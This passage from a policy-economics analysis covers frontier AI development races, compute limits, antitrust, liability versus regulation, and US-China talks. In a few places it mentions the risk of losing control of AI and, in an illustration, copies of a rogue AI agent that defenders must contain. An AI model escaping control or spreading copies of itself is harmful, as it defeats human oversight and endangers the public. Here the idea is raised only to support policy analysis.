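Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose three firms are racing, with a 60% chance of catastrophe. A firm gains 100 if it wins safely, and every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, so even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 20. If one firm dropped out, the risk would fall only to 55%, and that firm would expect to lose 55. If it stays, it expects to lose 60 from a catastrophe, but its one-in-three chance of winning if there is no catastrophe is worth 13. Its overall expected loss is 47 rather than 55, so it stays.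 All three would be better off if they stopped together.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the effect of racing. In its main scenario, three firms take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe along the way. A common limit on the share of computing power the firms use for capability research would extend that period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Requiring every firm to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, would lower the risk only to 54%.

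These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. The economist behind the paper, Li Gan, also adjusts how much an earlier arrival improves a firm's chance of winning until the firms choose to race at the assumed speed. By construction, the contest therefore accounts for whatever extra risk impatience and disregard for shared danger do not. On average, it contributes 65% of the extra risk in the main scenario and 44% when racing carries a 25% risk. The model also assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs only time and no dedicated computing power, which favours going slowly over spending more.

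In an earlier paper, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. All the players in that model end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the most reckless one. Polborn has thus reached opposite conclusions about additional firms from different assumptions, which is a good reason not to approve a merger based on one model.

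Economists also disagree about whether greater danger would end a race by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it wouldn't. If a catastrophe hurts all firms equally no matter who causes it, a firm faces the same loss whether or not it goes first, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. In their model, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when risk is low, may race or hold back when it is intermediate, and hold back when it is high.

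The disagreement seems to depend on whether a firm's own restraint reduces the danger. Waiting makes both firms safer if the rival also slows down, but it achieves nothing if the rival would take the same risk a week later.

Information about rivals also has a mixed effect. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms' capabilities are hidden. But Armstrong et al. find that firms can take more risk when they know their positions in the race, because a firm that knows it is only slightly behind has good reason to cut corners. Disclosure is more likely to help when firms can respond to each other over time than in a single final sprint.

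### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also raise safety, as it does among Tsoy's downstream firms, which pay for their own accidents and can take sales from a rival that has more accidents.

In the race models, most of the harm falls on outsiders or on all competitors together, and the winner keeps its advantage. A firm that spends more on safety therefore lowers its chance of winning and receives only part of the benefit. Changing either condition would weaken the incentive to cut safety. Customers who bore the harm and could recognise it would avoid a dangerous product even if it came first, and a firm could take the time to make its product safe if coming second were almost as profitable as coming first.

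The same company can face both kinds of competition. A bank that buys an AI agent will compare how often different agents make unauthorised payments, so developers compete to reduce those errors. The bank has much less reason to compare how well each developer has guarded against an engineered virus. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly predicts that fierce competition will lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident but neglect research on catastrophic ones. Its evidence of neglect is a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, which suggest a problem but don't show how common it is.

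A government could therefore make competition safer by publishing comparable test results for faults that customers care about.

### An experiment with human players

In most race models, firms calculate perfectly, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. A player who always chose unsafe development faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

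The planned comparison of the 60% and 90% groups showed no significant difference in how often players chose the unsafe option. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

Further analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people suggested that players responded to each other. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker and depends on which other factors the analysis includes. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

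This fits the idea that fear of a rival can sustain a race. But the researchers hadn't planned these tests in advance, so the findings are more likely to be flukes. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, while the main worry about AI firms is that they will harm other people.

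### Limits on computing power

Computing power is an obvious target for a policy on racing, because firms need it to develop more capable systems. They also need it for safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager ask when a higher price for it would make AI safer. Performance, p, grows with the computing power a firm uses to improve it, Xₚ, and safety, s, with the computing power it uses for safety, Xₛ:

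p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with computing power. The number θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

For identical firms, a higher price for computing power improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of a safe outcome start at 9 to 1, and a price increase makes each firm halve the computing power it uses for both purposes. If θ is 1.5, the odds improve to 10.7 to 1, because the weaker system is much easier to secure. If θ is 0.5, they fall to 7.6 to 1, because the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of a weaker system. Nobody has measured θ for the most capable AI systems, so a general tax on computing power could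 either improve or reduce safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises the risk on arrival only if the number of firms is above the critical level. Below that level, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms use some of them for safety. A limit on computing power is therefore more promising when many firms are racing. A rule could also restrict only capability research, but inspectors would have to tell it apart from safety work.

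A government could favour one developer instead of restricting them all. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single firm can bring the risk as close to zero as the government likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and the firm has no need to hurry. If capable systems are hard to secure, a smaller subsidy should usually go to the most productive firm. Helping a weaker firm catch up would narrow the leader's advantage and give both firms more reason to neglect safety.

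### Mergers, public developers and concentrated power

Industry consolidation also gives firms less reason to hurry, because each has fewer rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it improves welfare in some circumstances. But it doesn't remove the other causes of the safety gap. Even with no rivals, the firm in the running example spends $32 million on safety if its exposure is only $1 billion.

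A merger can also add dangers. If hospitals, banks and power companies depend on one model, a single fault can disrupt them all at once. Whoever controls the only system of its kind may also be able to dominate customers, competitors or even the government. Choi's and Jensen's models leave out this danger, so a comparison based only on their accident risks would make concentration look better than it is.

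Public developers may avoid some of these problems. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that puts safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. This depends on the project staying cautious. The Manhattan Project was also public, and it continued after the United States learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. A public AI project would need outside inspection and limits on who could use its results, because the government would otherwise be checking itself.

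A firm can also try to change the race by committing to slower and safer development. In the same model, a credible commitment can lead rivals to slow down too, and all of the firms may benefit. In Gan's model, however, when one firm adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and most of the benefit requires a rule that binds everyone. In both cases the commitment has to be believable, because rivals have little reason to slow down if the company can revise its promise next month.

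### The calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic had promised to stop developing its models if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). This is close to what Armstrong's model predicts, since only a firm with a comfortable lead can be careful without losing the race. It also shows that a commitment is fragile if the company that made it can rewrite it.

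Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore asked for coordination between firms and between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. But Altman pledged to admit embedded evaluators, not to develop AI more slowly. The endorsements suggest that firms may prefer to slow down if everyone else does, but they are weak evidence because agreeing with a rival's essay doesn't commit a firm to anything.

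Bueno de Mesquita concluded that firms may call for regulation for reasons other than public-minded restraint, because common rules can relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety for speed. That motive could explain both sincere and self-serving calls, so a better test of sincerity is whether a firm supports a specific limit that would bind it while it is ahead.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company that thinks it is behind has a commercial reason to reject a common pause, which would preserve its rivals' lead. Zuckerberg's example gives his view some support, since a firm can delay a faulty model without an industry agreement, but it doesn't show that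 firms wait long enough.

President Trump opposes slowing down for fear of China, and the accord he signed with six companies sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord's audits can reduce risk if they lead to more safety effort, but they don't slow the race, because each firm gains as much from speed as before. Anthropic slowed down on its own when it delayed its next model by at least six weeks in November. The race models don't rule out such a move, but they suggest that much of the benefit depends on how Anthropic's competitors respond.

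### Agreements between competitors

American firms that agreed to slow down could break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new products resembles a cartel's promise to restrict output. A safety motive may not be a defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that they could refuse to compete on price because price competition would make buildings unsafe.

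Competition law allows other kinds of cooperation. Firms may generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all, share research on safety, and help write technical standards, as long as these activities don't conceal an agreement on prices or output. American research ventures that register with the government already face lower damages if a court finds they broke competition law. Congress could go further and exempt specific safety agreements, preferably for a limited time and with an agency that supervises them and can reject them.

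The car industry shows why agreements between competitors need supervision. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI firms could likewise agree to provide only the cheapest acceptable level of safety and present this as responsible cooperation. An antitrust exemption should therefore allow them to agree on a minimum, while leaving each free to be safer.

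A law that imposes the same limit on every firm avoids most of these problems. It doesn't depend on the firms' promises, and a regulator can enforce it against a new competitor that never signed an agreement. Firms only have to trust that the regulator will catch cheaters.

### Relocation and foreign rivals

A developer may be able to avoid a national limit on training by training its models abroad. A rule on sales is harder to avoid, because the developer would have to give up the country's customers. The EU AI Act, for example, covers foreign providers that offer their models in the Union. But a rule on sales can't stop a developer from training a dangerous system abroad and using it only internally. Preventing that requires cooperation from the country where the data centres are.

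Foreign rivals also affect what a domestic limit achieves. If American firms slow down and Chinese firms don't, the American lead shrinks. In Armstrong's model, the leader would then have to choose less safety to stay ahead. A report by RAND, an American research institute, models the choice countries face and suggests that their incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology. Such a race would also leave less time for research on controlling AI and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research.

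This assumes that each country would rather race regardless of what the other does, as the firms in the table would. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this assumption. If each country would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, their situation looks more like that of the two firms that faced full liability, which rushed only when they expected each other to. Each country would then need reliable evidence that the other was holding back, which inspections of large data centres could provide. If one country would gain by racing even if the other held back, inspections alone wouldn't be enough, and an agreement would have to include penalties or share the benefits.

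The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about how fast to develop it. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the US statement refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

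Even the warning channel needs a lot of preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thought the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes agreement harder.

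The talks could still help prepare for a limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier when competitors can't hide what they have developed, and shared testing methods would give the two governments a common way to describe their companies' systems. But these arrangements don't require either government to reveal its companies' most advanced systems, and a country warned of an incident learns nothing about how fast the other is advancing.

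## Choosing and combining instruments

A government can use several instruments at once, but it has limited staff and political support, so it needs to know which to rely on most. Economists have two classic tests for this. Martin Weitzman's, from 1974, compares setting a price with setting a quantity. Steven Shavell's, from 1984, compares making firms pay for harm with regulating them before harm occurs.

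### Prices and quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman considers a regulator that doesn't know exactly what it costs firms to comply. If the regulator sets a price, such as a tax on each percentage point of risk, how far firms reduce the risk depends on their costs. If it sets a quantity, such as a ceiling on risk, it knows the result but not the cost. A regulator that knew the costs could reach the same outcome either way.

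For small errors, the expected advantage of the price over the quantity is

σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of marginal cost around the regulator's estimate, c is how steeply marginal cost rises as firms do more, and b is how steeply the marginal benefit falls. The price is better if c is greater than b. When the marginal benefit hardly changes, the regulator can set the price equal to it and let firms find the right amount. When it falls steeply, missing the right amount causes large losses, so the regulator should fix the amount. Fixing the amount also works better when marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small error in the price then causes a large change in what firms do.

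In the running example, this means the 20 in the risk formula becomes either 10 or 30. The two values are equally likely, and only the firm knows which is correct. Halving the risk takes about $7 million of safety effort at 10 and about $21 million at 30. The best level of spending is $46 million in the first case and $105 million in the second.

Each percentage point of risk costs society $100 million in expectation, however high the risk already is, so b is zero and a price should work better than a ceiling. If the firm has to pay $100 million per point, it chooses the best level in both cases. A ceiling of 0.2% makes it spend $39 million in one case, which wastes about $3 million, and $117 million in the other, which wastes about $2 million. The average waste is $2.6 million, and Weitzman's formula predicts $2.5 million.

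The ranking reverses, and a cap becomes better than a fee, if harm turns catastrophic beyond some threshold. Suppose defenders could contain at most 10,000 copies of a rogue AI agent. A fee per copy might lead a firm to run 8,000 copies if demand was low and 12,000 if it was high, whereas a cap of 10,000 would keep the firm within the limit in both cases. Weitzman's example is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. But a regulator rarely knows where such a threshold lies. If it could be anywhere between 5,000 and 50,000 copies, expected harm rises gradually with the number of copies, and an exact cap has less of an advantage.

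Some features of frontier AI favour quantities over prices even without a threshold. Weitzman shows that the case for quantities is stronger when costs and benefits are high in the same cases. If the most capable systems are both the hardest to make safe and the most dangerous, a uniform price leads firms to do less safety work where it is worth most. The case for prices is stronger when many firms have unrelated costs, because the firms with the lowest costs then do more of the work, but frontier AI has only a few developers with similar technology.

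Weitzman also mentions that a price works badly if a regulator can easily check whether a firm has met a requirement but can't measure its performance on a scale. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran a test but can't measure the remaining risk precisely, so regulators can't yet use either the tax that did so well above or the ceiling. The more realistic choice is between requiring safety effort and making firms pay for accidents.

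### Liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm it causes, whether it would escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

An AI developer usually knows more than the government about its own system and what precautions cost. This favours liability, which lets the firm choose its precautions. But the government may know more about dangers that all developers share, such as which step in making a biological weapon stops most amateurs. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers harm with one component that only the firm knows and another that only the regulator knows. If firms underestimate the second component, a standard can require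 the precautions they would otherwise omit.

A developer can pay for bad legal advice or a deleted database, but perhaps not for a $10 billion accident, and certainly not for one as costly as Covid-19. Developers are also more likely to escape suit for the largest harms. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that liability uses what victims know about how they were harmed. A business whose AI agent sends money to the wrong account knows which agent did it, whereas the victims of an engineered virus may never trace it to an AI model.

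Administrative cost is harder to assess. Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage Of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2011) that negligence is cheaper to enforce because courts act only after harm, while inspectors also have to examine firms that never cause an accident. He argues that this also lets courts examine conduct in more detail. But estimates in Shavell's 2008 article put the cost of lawsuits at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. If that held for a $10 billion accident, even a firm at the 0.2% target would create $20 million in expected legal costs, more than the cost of a $5 million inspection. One enormous case might cost proportionally less than the ordinary suits behind the estimates. Still, there are so few frontier developers that the cost of inspecting them all is a weak argument against regulation.

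Overall, Shavell's test favours liability for everyday AI failures and regulation for catastrophes. The running example shows that the choice between them depends heavily on the firm's ability to pay. Suppose again that only the firm knows whether the number in the formula is 10 or 30, that damages are its only loss, and that it releases the system under every rule. Waste is the total cost to society minus what that cost would be in the best outcome.

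| Rule | Safety effort if 10 / if 30 ($ million) | Waste if 10 / if 30 ($ million) | Average waste ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required spend of $78 million | 78 / 78 | 23 / 17 | 20 |
| Liability, firm has $4 billion | 37 / 78 | 6 / 17.5 | 12 |
| Liability, firm has $4 billion, half of suits fail | 30 / 57 | 24 / 72 | 48 |
| Liability, firm has $1 billion | 23 / 36 | 67 / 201 | 134 |
| Liability, firm has $4 billion, plus a required minimum of $46 million | 46 / 78 | 0 / 17.5 | 9 |

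With $4 billion at stake, the firm spends too little, but it adjusts its spending to what it knows, and on average this adjustment matters more than the shortfall. With $1 billion at stake, it has too little to lose, and the required spend does much better. The two approaches do equally well when the firm has about $3.2 billion at stake. The regulator could improve the requirement by raising it to $85 million, since underspending costs more than overspending, but this would only reduce the average waste to $19 million.

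Liability's lead is fragile. If half of suits fail, a firm with $4 billion does much worse under liability than under the required spend.

### A standard with liability behind it

Combining the two instruments, as in the last row of the table, works better than using either alone. The $46 million minimum raises the firm's spending when safety is cheap, and liability pushes it beyond the minimum when safety is expensive. Shavell's 1983 model gives the same result more generally. It also shows that liability allows a lower minimum, here $46 million instead of $85 million. If the firm has only $1 billion, liability is too weak to help, and the best minimum is again $85 million.

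Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy, while other scholars want it to fill gaps until regulation arrives. They disagree partly about how much of the harm developers would pay for, and that share differs between everyday errors and catastrophes.

More recent work also supports combining the two. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal to make AI agents obey the law. The people who proposed it think a mixture of advance requirements and later liability would probably work best, with the emphasis on advance requirements because violations can be hard to detect and legal immunities can block claims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that the law also needs ways to respond afterwards, because even a sophisticated list of risks can't reliably predict harms that emerge only in use.

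A standard also helps when even full liability leaves safety effort too low. In the racing example, a $500 million prize cut a fully liable firm's safety effort from $78 million to $64 million, and a $78 million minimum would bring it back up.

### Should compliance protect a firm from liability?

Legislators sometimes offer firms a compliance defence, which protects a firm from damages if it met the standard. In the original example, with 20 in the formula, a firm that can pay the full $10 billion spends $78 million on safety without the defence. If meeting a $50 million standard excuses it from damages, the firm has no reason to spend more than $50 million, and society is $34 million worse off.

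A defence can be useful if the standard is right. Like the negligence rule, a defence with a $78 million standard lets the firm release its $90 million product. A defence also protects firms from courts' mistakes, which can lead firms to take excessive care. But a standard that is right this year may be too weak next year, and a firm with a complete defence has little reason to look for better precautions.

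*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would protect certified developers from liability for their customers' misuse. If misuse accounts for most of the harm, nearly all of a developer's incentive to prevent harm would then have to come from the certification requirements. *Operational Agency* proposes weaker protection, with a developer's records of good practice counting as evidence of reasonable care. Under the EU's new directive on defective products, courts presume a defect if a product broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, but following the rules does not generally clear the firm of liability. Firms therefore have a clear standard to meet and still have a reason to do more than it requires.

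According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), a high-risk system that meets the official European technical standards is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. This presumption covers compliance with the Act, not liability for damages. It could still discourage new methods, because experience with other EU products suggests that complying in any other way becomes slower and more expensive.

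*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a different kind of protection, for firms that find their own violations through audits, report them promptly and fix them. Suppose the fine is $100 million and a regulator has a 25% chance of finding the violation on its own. The firm will report it only if the reduced fine plus the cost of the repair is less than $25 million, the expected fine if it stays silent. Without such a reduction, a firm may prefer not to look for violations. The protection should apply only to fines, not to victims' claims, or it would weaken liability again.

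### Other combinations

Insurance needs both liability and audits. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object to the idea that insurance could, without liability, make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Without liability, a firm would have no damages to insure against. Audits let the insurer charge careless firms more, which prevents the moral hazard described earlier. The combination can fail if the insurer, the regulator and the customers all rely on the same audit, since one mistake would mislead them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favors insurance over newer market-based schemes because the insurance industry is mature, but it doesn't compare insurance in depth with licensing or direct supervision, so it can't show that insurance could replace them.

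Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that a government should use liability fully and add a tax only for harm that firms don't pay for through lawsuits. If victims could prove causation in half of cases, the tax would cover the other half. Charging for all the harm twice would raise safety spending in the original example from $78 million to $92 million. That would waste only $4 million, but it would raise the firm's total cost from $98 million to $112 million and stop a larger number of useful products.

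A subsidy has much less effect on safety once firms must meet a high minimum for safety spending. With a $50 million minimum, a tax credit would have to cover about 59% of a firm's safety spending before the firm chose to exceed the minimum. With a $78 million minimum, a 25% credit costs nearly $20 million and doesn't change safety effort. The credit could still make it profitable to release a useful product. A firm that would earn $75 million from its product would drop it under the $78 million minimum without the credit, even if extra benefits to users made it worth releasing. But the credit would also make it profitable to release a product with no extra benefits, which would cost society more than it was worth.

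Public money used alongside liability is better spent on research that rivals can copy. Even Weil, one of liability's strongest supporters, says in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability can't solve public-good problems by itself.

### Revising policy as evidence arrives

Rules can become outdated because of what they measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major frontier AI law, in force or in draft, assumed that new capabilities came mainly from larger pretraining runs. Developers have since found other ways to add capabilities, so a model can become more dangerous without crossing a threshold based on training. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold without new legislation. Weitzman's caution about flexible agencies applies here, since an agency that can easily change its rules may also give in more easily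 to special interests. A regulator can reduce that risk by announcing in advance what evidence would make it tighten or loosen a rule.

An accident is stronger evidence about risk than a year without one. Suppose a regulator oversees 20 new models a year and thinks it equally likely that they all have a 2% risk of an accident or all have a 0.2% risk. After one year with at least one accident, it should put the probability of the higher risk at about 89%. After five years without an accident, that probability should still be 14%. If the models share their flaws and so all fail together or not at all, five years without an accident lower the probability only from 50% to 48%. Before loosening a rule, a regulator should therefore require evidence beyond a clean record, such as fewer near misses or better results in tests the developer hasn't seen.

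Better information is also valuable. If all 20 models were alike, learning whether the number in the formula was 10 or 30 would save about $19 million per model compared with the best single requirement, or nearly $380 million a year. But the regulator can't rely on the firm to report this number truthfully. A firm with a hard-to-secure system would gain by claiming that safety was cheap, because it would then be required to spend only $46 million, leaving a risk of about 2.2%.

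The order in which instruments take effect also matters. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, while the new product liability rules still apply from December 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026) reports that Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, recommends lighter upfront duties in exchange for stronger monitoring and liability afterwards. This exchange is plausible for injuries but works less well for biased hiring software, because discrimination alone doesn't give victims a claim under the product liability directive. They would have to rely on other laws.

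The US law professor Kevin Frazier supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, partly because he thinks norms for AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that the moratorium risked replacing emerging accountability with a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's objection applies more strongly to negligence, which requires a norm of reasonable care, than to strict liability. Suspending claims would also deprive courts and insurers of cases to learn from.

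Irreversible choices call for more caution. A regulator can lower an excessive safety requirement the next year, although the money already spent is lost, but it can't recall an open-weight model after release. Irreversibility doesn't necessarily change which instrument is best, however. Baldursson et al. (2004) found that accounting for it made no substantive difference to the choice between taxes and tradable quotas.

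### When the target is disputed

A regulator may have to act before people agree on how much safety they want. Suppose one side thinks an accident would do $1 billion of harm and the other thinks it would do $100 billion. In the original example, these estimates imply safety spending targets of $32 million and $124 million. If the regulator sets a minimum of $78 million, halfway between the two, the loss is $28 million if the first side is right and $134 million if the second is. A minimum of $94 million limits the loss to $42 million either way. This minimum is closer to the higher target because spending too little can cost much more than spending too much.

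This rule gives both sides a reason to exaggerate, since a more extreme claim moves the minimum. The regulator therefore has to decide publicly which estimates are credible enough to count. The compromise also can't settle whether to release the system, because release would be worth the risk if the harm were $1 billion but not if it were $100 billion. A limited, reversible release could provide evidence about some of the dangers.

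Some measures are useful whichever side is right. Incident reporting, access for auditors and research on measuring risk could change the estimates, and the regulator can adjust the minimum accordingly. Liability also needs less agreement in advance, because a court values harm that has already happened. But evidence can't resolve a dispute about how much future generations should count, or whether a firm may endanger people who gain nothing from its product. On those questions, the regulator should publish what each answer would cost and whom it would protect, and leave the choice to elected representatives. The interim minimum should stay in force while they decide, because otherwise the firm would choose its own level of safety.
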